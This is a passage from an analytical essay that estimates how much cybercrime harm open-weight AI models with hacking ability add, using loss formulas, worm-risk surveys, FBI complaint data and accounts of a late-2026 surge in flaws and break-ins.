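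The row for open weights was hypothetical when the paper came out on 20 July 2026, because Mythos Preview was little more than three months old and open models were still four to seven months behind closed ones. It became a real case in November, when Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched the later Mythos 5 in AISI's hacking tests.

The method can be applied to a real release, Kimi K3, which completed a 32-step simulated attack of the same kind in one of ten attempts. With a 10% success rate in the two large-company rows, the method gives $52.9 billion for a public interface and about $106 billion for open weights. The second figure would be a 21% rise in worldwide cybercrime, but only $6 billion of it depends on the model's test result. The rest would be the same for an open model that failed the test completely, and offenders already had several such models.

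### The authors' caveats and the effect of defence

Anterola and colleagues warn against using their figures in release decisions without independent checks. They treat the ten kinds of attack as separate, although criminals often use stolen passwords to start a ransomware attack, so some losses may be counted twice. They also haven't replaced the single values with ranges. They note that the harm could also be greater than estimated. If a model could run attacks entirely by itself, the number of criminals would no longer limit the number of attempts, and the true q could be far higher than 20%.

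Their one confident conclusion is that public access to a model of this ability would add more than $1 billion a year in harm, a threshold they borrow from the state laws as a rough yardstick. Even with a baseline of $100 billion, the low end of GovAI's range, the added harm is $13.6 billion. But this check changes only the baseline. If every q were about a seventieth as large, so that phishing attempts rose by 0.3% instead of 20%, the added harm would be below $1 billion. Such a small effect is plausible for a single release, because offenders already have similar tools.

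The estimate also leaves out any help the model gives to defenders. The team tested how much this matters by reducing the added harm in the first four rows, which comes to $49.65 billion:

| Harm that defenders prevent in the first four rows | Total added harm |
|---|---|
| 0% | $67.9 billion |
| 25% | $55.5 billion |
| 50% | $43.1 billion |
| 75% | $30.7 billion |

If defenders prevented all the harm in the first four rows, about $18.25 billion would remain from the other six. The team chose those four because it believes AI defences work best against common attacks, a view it describes as its own judgement.

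These offsets can only shrink the added harm, so the estimate can never show a net benefit. But a better spam filter also stops messages written without AI, so defensive AI could reduce the baseline loss too. If it cut the $260 billion baseline in the first four rows by about 19%, the saving would cancel the $49.65 billion, and a cut of about 26% would cancel the $67.9 billion. Nobody has shown that a single model would reduce losses that much, but the evidence for a 20% rise in phishing is no better.

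The paper's proposed safety threshold doesn't depend on these sums. A developer would have to add safeguards once its model completed the whole 32-step attack within a fixed computing budget. To prevent one lucky attempt from triggering the requirement, the team would require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But with the standard method it chose (Clopper–Pearson), the lower end is above zero whenever there is at least one success, so one lucky attempt would still be enough.

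### A rare ability in many more hands

Halstead and Righetti, of GovAI, study worms (programs that spread between computers by themselves) that destroy or encrypt data. The best known are WannaCry and NotPetya, both from 2017, which they estimate cost about $1 billion and $10 billion respectively. They think the worst versions of these attacks could have cost around $100 billion. WannaCry contained an accidental off switch that stopped it after seven hours, and NotPetya's makers had tried to confine the damage to Ukraine.

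The difficult part of making such a worm is developing what the report calls an "elite exploit", an attack on widely used software that gives the attacker extensive remote control of a computer and spreads without anyone clicking on anything. What happened in 2017 suggests that this is the main obstacle. In April, a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked exploits developed by the US National Security Agency, and within two months other attackers had used them in both worms. The people surveyed for the report also thought developing an elite exploit was much harder than the other tasks, in many cases ten or more times harder.

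The risk model has three parts: how many attackers can make a worm, how willing they are to release it, and how much damage it would do. There is some historical evidence on willingness. Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms, some of which infected tens of millions of computers. Better security then made this much harder, and states carried out the recent major attacks.

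Halstead and Righetti compare a world in which AI stops improving with one in which a study at the end of 2025 finds that AI enables 25% of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone, to develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. They assume by default that the model has open weights and no safeguards.

The 25% is the share of one group of hackers that becomes able to do something new, not a share of users. It is an assumption of the scenario rather than a prediction. How many of these hackers would then release a worm is a separate question.

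An example with invented numbers shows how the parts combine. Suppose there are 1,000 moderately skilled hackers, the model enables 250 of them to develop an elite exploit, and each of the 250 has a 0.1% chance of releasing a worm in a given year. The chance of at least one worm is then:

1 − 0.999^250 ≈ 22%

If the first worm costs $10 billion, the expected loss is about $2.2 billion a year. If each hacker's chance were 1%, the chance of at least one worm would be 92% and the expected loss $9.2 billion. Making the hackers ten times as willing raises the loss only about fourfold because the calculation, like the report's risk model, counts only the first major worm of the year.

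The researchers ran a pilot survey of cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) between July 2025 and January 2026. Each round had only 17 to 21 respondents, who had read a draft of the report. They estimated the parts of the risk model and also estimated the total risk directly.

In the risk model, the new ability raises the expected yearly damage from the first major worm by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion. In the direct estimates, it roughly triples the median chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in 2026, and raises the median expected damage from all worms two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. The direct estimates are higher probably partly because they include later worms in the same year.

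The direct estimates also imply a high baseline. For example, if damage with the new ability were $20 billion a year, and that were two to five times the damage without it, the baseline would be $4 billion to $10 billion a year. Averaged over a decade, WannaCry and NotPetya together caused only about $1 billion in damage a year. The respondents may still be right, since a 5% yearly chance of a $100 billion worm would alone add $5 billion to expected annual damage, but no past worm has caused $100 billion in damage.

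Respondents agreed on the overall scale but also disagreed widely about the parts, especially about how willing states are to release worms and how capable mid-level attackers are. The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought that keeping the model closed with safeguards, or giving vetted defenders a four-month head start, would reduce the risk compared with open release. But some respondents doubted that four months would be enough, or thought that releasing the weights afterwards would undo much of the benefit. Respondents also expected safeguards to stop mainly the less skilled attackers.

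In the survey, the median expert expected AI to pass the 25% test in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative because Mythos is much better at developing exploits than earlier models. When they wrote, they didn't think AI had passed the test, because nobody had publicly released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards, but they found it difficult to rule out that an open-weight model as capable as Mythos would pass. Kimi K3.1 Pro is now close to being such a model. However, AISI tested it on simulated company networks, and success there doesn't establish that it can help a moderately skilled hacker develop an elite exploit.

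### Why loss figures say little about worms

Most years have no major worm, so their loss figures include no major worm damage for the formula to multiply. Averaging over many years helps only a little. If worms cost $11 billion in one year out of ten, the average is $1.1 billion a year, about 0.2% of $500 billion. If moderately skilled hackers caused none of that damage, their uplift is undefined, because it would be a percentage increase from zero.

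Waiting for more data doesn't help much either. Suppose a release raises the yearly chance of a major worm from 5% to 15%. The chance of going ten years without one is about 60% at the lower rate and 20% at the higher one. Ten years without a major worm would therefore be only weak evidence that the release had made no difference.

Estimates for other rare disasters avoid this problem by multiplying a change in probability by the damage of a single event. The LessWrong post *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* uses this method for biological weapons, and estimates around 100,000 expected deaths a year if developers openly release models that significantly help amateurs. It assumes that the annual chance of a pandemic like COVID-19 rises by "somewhat more than 0.1%" and that COVID-19 killed around 30 million people. A rise of exactly 0.1 percentage points would give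 30,000 deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 requires a rise of about 0.3 points or a worse pandemic. The result depends heavily on the number of reasonably competent terrorists, which records of past losses can't provide.

Anterola and colleagues include rare attacks in a yearly total. Their baseline has 1.2 successful national-scale attacks a year at $10 billion each and six successful attacks on critical infrastructure at $3 billion each. This is more than one NotPetya every year, although Halstead and Righetti think WannaCry and NotPetya were plausibly the most damaging cyberattacks ever. Anterola and colleagues estimate that an AI model would add only about $10 million a year across these two categories, because almost all the extra attempts fail. Halstead and Righetti's estimate for worms alone is at least a hundred times as large, mainly because they assume a quarter of moderately skilled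 hackers could get past the hardest step. A trial that gave such hackers a model and three months to develop an elite exploit would do more to resolve this disagreement than a better figure for yearly losses.

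## Checking the estimate against recorded crime

Estimates for worms are hard to test because major worms are rare. Estimates for ordinary cybercrime are also hard to test, even though it causes losses every year. In the worked example, a user share of 10% and an uplift of 20% imply that the model will add 2% to losses. Checking this requires knowing what victims would have lost without the model, which isn't on record. An analyst has to forecast that amount from earlier years and compare it with recorded losses, and the test works only if the error in the forecast is smaller than the 2% effect.

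### Why a 2% rise would disappear in the totals

The FBI's complaint register, IC3, has a series consistent enough to try this. The 2019 figure comes from The Record's *FBI: Cybercrime losses exceeded $4.2 billion in 2020* (2021), and the others come from the FBI.

| Year | Reported losses | Growth | 2% of the year's losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $3.5 billion | – | $70 million |
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | 20% | $84 million |
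| 2021 | $6.9 billion | 64% | $138 million |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | 49% | $206 million |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | 21% | $250 million |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | 33% | $332 million |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | 26% | $418 million |

Losses grew by $4.3 billion in 2025, about ten times the increase a 2% effect would produce. Growth varies so much from year to year that an analyst can't reliably subtract it, as they could if it were steady.

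Suppose the analyst assumes that growth in 2026 will resemble the previous six years. In logarithms, growth averaged 0.298 (about 35% a year) with a standard deviation of 0.126. The margin of error for a 90% range is then:

0.126 × √(1 + 1/6) × 2.015 ≈ 0.274, and e^0.274 ≈ 1.31

The 1/6 accounts for error in the average, which is based on only six years, and 2.015 is the multiplier for a 90% range with so few observations. The forecast for 2026 is about $28 billion, and dividing and multiplying it by 1.31 gives a range of about $21 billion to $37 billion. A model that added 2% would raise the expected total by about $560 million, which is too small to detect within that range.

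In an otherwise typical year, a model would have to raise losses by about 31% to push the total above that range. With a user share of 10%, its users would have to do about four times as much harm as they would with their next best tool. Even an increase as large as the open-weights figure from Anterola and colleagues, which is 27% of their baseline, could easily go unnoticed, so the totals can rule out only very high estimates.

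Waiting for more data doesn't help much. If a release raises losses by 2% and they stay 2% higher, growth is higher than usual only in the first year. If new releases add two percentage points to growth every year, the effect builds up, but an analyst would still need about 110 years of data to have an even chance of noticing it.

The figures also arrive late. The FBI published its 2025 totals in April 2026. Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, so figures for the first full year with that model, 2027, should appear around April 2028. Some victims report even later. In 2025 an FBI programme called Operation Level Up contacted 3,780 people who were losing money to cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78% of them didn't know it was a scam. The FBI estimates that the programme saved them $226 million that year, so one police operation can offset more than half of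 a 2% rise.

Looking at single crime types doesn't help much either. Between 2024 and 2025, losses rose by 97% for government impersonation, 32% for investment fraud and 10% for business email compromise, and fell by 36% for goods that buyers never received or sellers never got paid for. Comparing crimes that a model would be expected to affect with crimes that it wouldn't would also be noisy, because losses for each type can change this much in a year.

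### The jump that had not appeared by 2025

AI models became far better at writing text and code between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and 2025, but there was no matching jump in recorded cybercrime. Losses reported to IC3 were $1.5 billion in 2016, according to ASIS's *Americans Report $4.2 Billion Lost to Cybercrime and Fraud in 2020*. They then grew by an average of 38% a year until 2022, but by only 27% a year from 2022 to 2024. In 2025 this slowdown was a reasonable argument against the more alarming forecasts, and reported losses grew by a similar 26% that year.

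The argument works well against large effects. If AI had doubled reported losses by 2025, losses without AI would have been about $10.4 billion that year, almost the same as in 2022. Fraud without AI would have had to stop growing just as AI began adding to losses, which is hard to believe. The argument has almost no force against an effect of 2%, or even 10%.

Several explanations could account for the lack of a jump in recorded crime, and they have different implications for the estimate. Offenders may have lacked the skill to use the models, or been held up by other steps such as moving the money, in which case uplift was small. They may have used AI for work they already did adequately by other means, which would produce many facilitated attacks but few added ones. Defenders may have improved at the same time, so that offenders gained a lot from AI but victims lost no more than before.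 Or crime may have increased without the increase showing in the data. GovAI favours caution for this last reason, arguing that the data are too incomplete and ambiguous to detect incremental increases directly.

The relevant abilities may also have arrived only recently. AISI describes the progress of two closed models in April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, as among the largest jumps in hacking ability since its tests began. If this explanation is right, crime figures up to 2025 are a poor guide to what comparable open-weight models will do.

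### Complaints that mention AI

The FBI began to mark complaints as AI-related in 2025, when those complaints accounted for about 4% of losses. This share is a poor measure of losses from crimes that used AI, because the FBI marks any complaint that refers to AI. That would include a complaint from someone who put money into a fake "AI trading" scheme, even if the criminals used no AI.

The mark also misses AI use that the victim didn't notice. AI-related complaints account for 7% of losses from investment fraud but only 1% of those from business email compromise, where a well-written message gives the victim no reason to mention AI. AI-related investment losses were $632 million out of a total of over $8 billion, and the FBI interprets this gap as a sign that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. That is probably true, but the gap would exist even if most of these scammers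 used no AI.

There is no earlier year to compare with, so the next report should give the first growth rate. That rate will be difficult to interpret, because people who have read about AI scams are more likely to mention AI when they complain. Having trained analysts classify a random sample of complaints by the same criteria every year would be more informative. Even then, the result would measure facilitated crime and would rarely identify the model.

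### Black October

In August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai warned that its new model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened safeguards (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). A wave of serious flaws and break-ins, which people in the industry called "Black October", came two months later. It involved discovered flaws, attacks and losses, three different things that newspapers covered as a single surge.

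The evidence is clearest for software flaws. Silcock (2026), in *Is this the new cyber normal?*, lists eight sets of problems from about one week, including a batch of Linux flaws that someone accidentally posted in the wrong group chat. The best known was a pair of flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that they scored 9.2 out of 10 for severity and that the developers had to schedule emergency fixes after details leaked. A rise in reported flaws isn't harm in itself, and it may even mean fewer break-ins later if defenders found the flaws first.

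Some flaws did lead to attacks. In September the US cybersecurity agency CISA added a flaw in GitLab, a platform where programmers store code, to its list of flaws that attackers are known to use. Government agencies had three days to install the fix (Fadilpašić, 2026, *CISA warns hackers are exploiting this max severity GitLab flaw*). In October hackers used a GitLab flaw against the developers of Alpine Linux, an operating system, according to *Max-Severity GitLab Vulnerability Exploited Against Alpine Linux* (Arghire, 2026).

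The overall increase in attacks is less clear. Sygnia, an Israeli company that helps victims of break-ins, counted three times as many attacks in October as a year earlier, and on 29 October it turned away as many victims as in the first six months of the year. But EconoTimes' *Cybersecurity Response Capacity Tightens as October Incident Volumes Rise* (2026) adds that the numbers at some other companies stayed close to the previous year's. One company's caseload can also grow because it gains customers. *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026) quotes the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre as speaking in November of "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. This forecast suggests that he thought the worst was still to come.

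Losses are the least certain. The News International's *Cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026) reports that even ransomware gangs were overloaded. If so, they had broken into more companies than they could extort, and ransoms would have risen less than break-ins. But victims who can't get expert help may take longer to recover, which would raise the damage per attack.

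The FBI's totals for 2026 won't settle whether the estimate is right, because IC3 misses some of the largest thefts. North Korean hackers stole $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025, according to Surnow's *Who Pays?*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Losses in the FBI's whole "cyber threats" group for that year total $518 million, so they can't include the Bybit theft.

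The events led Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, to reconsider a claim he had made a few weeks earlier. He had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Claude Mythos had leaked in April, because GLM-5.3 was about as capable, its weights had been public for over a month, and little had visibly changed. He added that people who warned of crippling attacks from current open models had made a falsifiable prediction that was likely to be wrong.

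On 30 October Lambert largely stood by this, but said he was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. He expected software companies to go through an expensive change in how they work, and said the chaos had so far mostly affected people who run large digital services. He also took the strain on response companies as a sign that the system was working.

His original test was too easy for open models to pass. It covered only a month, which is less time than many companies need to install a fix and much less than it takes to compile loss figures. It also looked for "crippling" attacks, but a model could add $10 billion a year in harm through thousands of ordinary crimes. Still, little of what happened in October can be traced to an open model, so it doesn't prove his critics right either.

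### Tracing losses to one open model

If losses in 2026 were 40% above the forecast, something unusual would have happened, but no one could work out from a yearly total how much any one model had added. GLM-5.2, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro all came out between June and November, alongside several stronger closed models.

Evidence from individual cases is scarce because nobody has logs of how offenders use an open model. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that the greater danger comes from attackers who can use an open model to search for unknown flaws "in the shadows". The claim is plausible but hard to test, because the most successful attackers would leave the least evidence.

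Investigators would struggle to recognise a model by the style of its code if it was trained on another model's outputs. Researchers at the company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai had trained GLM-5.2 on the outputs of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios. Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment. If the researchers are right, code from GLM-5.2 might look like code from either closed model. Offenders can also fine-tune an open model, which changes its style.

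A change in how people report crime or how the FBI classifies complaints can also look like a change in crime. Phishing complaints to IC3 from people aged 60 and over rose from 2,856 in 2023 to 48,064 in 2025, while phishing complaints from everyone fell by 36%. A change in reporting or classification seems a much more likely cause of the rise among older people than a new AI tool for deceiving them. Crime itself also changes for reasons other than a new model. Cases involving cryptocurrency made up 54% of all reported losses in 2025, so a fall in its price or a raid on a few large scam centres could outweigh the effect of any one model.

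### What defenders gain

The formula for added harm counts only what offenders gain. If better defence removes a proportion d of all losses, and new entrants are left out, the net change is:

net change = L × ((1 + s × u) × (1 − d) − 1)

When s × u is 2%, a d of just under 2% cancels the whole increase.

There is good evidence that AI helps find flaws. Surnow cites an Anthropic report that large technology companies using Mythos found unknown flaws five to ten times as fast as before, and more than 10,000 within a month of its release. Mozilla used Mythos on the Firefox browser and made as many fixes in 30 days as it normally makes in 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug*. Open models also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a website that hosts models, used GLM-5.2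 to help defend itself during a breach. Hugging Face's chief executive thinks a system that stops one attack can stop millions more, though a critic in the same article calls this overstated.

But finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they install the fix, and publishing the fix shows attackers where the flaw was. According to Surnow, the average time between a flaw's disclosure and its use in an attack fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 1.5 days in 2026. Firefox updates itself, but the fixes Anthropic studied in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* had a median wait of 19 days before release. Businesses often take weeks or months to fix their software. A burst of discoveries can therefore raise losses before it lowers them.

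Only about 50 organisations could use Mythos for the first two months, and about 200 later, most of them large multinationals. Since open models trail closed ones by roughly four to seven months on hacking tests, these organisations get a head start on attackers who rely on open models. Small firms get no head start, because they have to wait for a capable open model, which attackers get on the same day. A small firm may also have nobody who can use the model.

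A fall in total losses can hide a rise among small firms. Suppose large firms as a group lose $100 billion a year, and small firms lose the same. A new model adds 2% to both groups' losses, and better defence then cuts losses by 5% at large firms only. Large firms now lose $3.1 billion less than before and small firms lose $2 billion more, so the total falls by $1.1 billion.

Most reported losses also come from fraud, which doesn't depend on software flaws. A safer browser doesn't help someone who sends their savings to a fake investment site. An analyst should therefore use a separate d for fraud, and set it close to zero unless there is evidence that banks or messaging services are using AI to stop scams. Loss figures also leave out spending on defence. If companies spend an extra $5 billion to prevent $8 billion of added losses, the loss figures stay the same, but the release has still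 cost them $5 billion.

### Signals that could narrow the estimate

Because total losses are a crude test of the estimate, GovAI suggests watching for AI-generated code in malware, talk of AI tools on criminal forums, and changes in the labour market for fraud. Insurance claims, surveys and incident reports could add to this evidence. Each of these sources is relevant to a different input to the estimate.

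| Signal | What it could update | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written code in malware | s, for break-ins | Careful offenders remove the traces |
| Forum discussion | s, and E if beginners report success | People stop posting about methods that have become routine |
| Jobs in fraud operations | u, for fraud | Many scam centres use forced labour, so job adverts and wages miss them |
| Insurance claims | L, and the damage per attack | Insurers change prices and exclusions, and many victims have no insurance |
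| Repeated victim surveys | L | A few very large losses can change the average |
| Incident reports | N and L, and s if reports name the tools | A new reporting rule raises the count by itself |

Measuring the user share better would narrow the estimate most, because that share contributes the most uncertainty. Suppose investigators examine a random sample of 200 ransomware attacks and find traces of a particular open model in ten. If they recognise such traces half the time, the true share is about 10%, with a 90% range of roughly 5% to 15%. Replacing the earlier range of 1% to 30% with this one would reduce the ratio between the top and bottom of the range for added harm from about 160 to about 51. The investigators would still have to weight the attacks by their losses and test how often they miss the model, perhaps by planting known samples.

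Uplift is harder to observe. The number of victims each worker handles in a fraud operation would be good evidence, and police could collect it from records seized in raids. Insurance claims could help with break-ins, because insurers can separate the number of claims per thousand policies from the cost of each claim. A model that makes attacks more frequent should raise the number of claims, and one that makes them more destructive should raise the cost of each. Neither figure isolates the effect of one model, so a rise in either would be evidence about the combined effect of all the tools offenders use.

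Repeated surveys avoid the problem of who chooses to complain, but they need to be very large. In the British survey of 2,180 businesses, 43% had a breach or attack and about 6.9% suffered harm. Suppose a second survey of the same size used the same questions. The share attacked would have to rise to about 45.5%, and the share harmed to about 8.1%, before chance alone would produce such a rise less than one time in twenty. For the share harmed, that is a relative rise of 18%. To detect a relative rise of 2%, each survey would need about 180,000 businesses.

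Compulsory incident reports could cover far more victims than any survey, and could record what tools investigators found. But the number of reports will jump when a rule takes effect and keep rising as companies learn about it. A rule that starts in the same month as a major release is therefore of little use for judging that release. Governments that want this evidence need to start collecting it well before the model they are worried about comes out.
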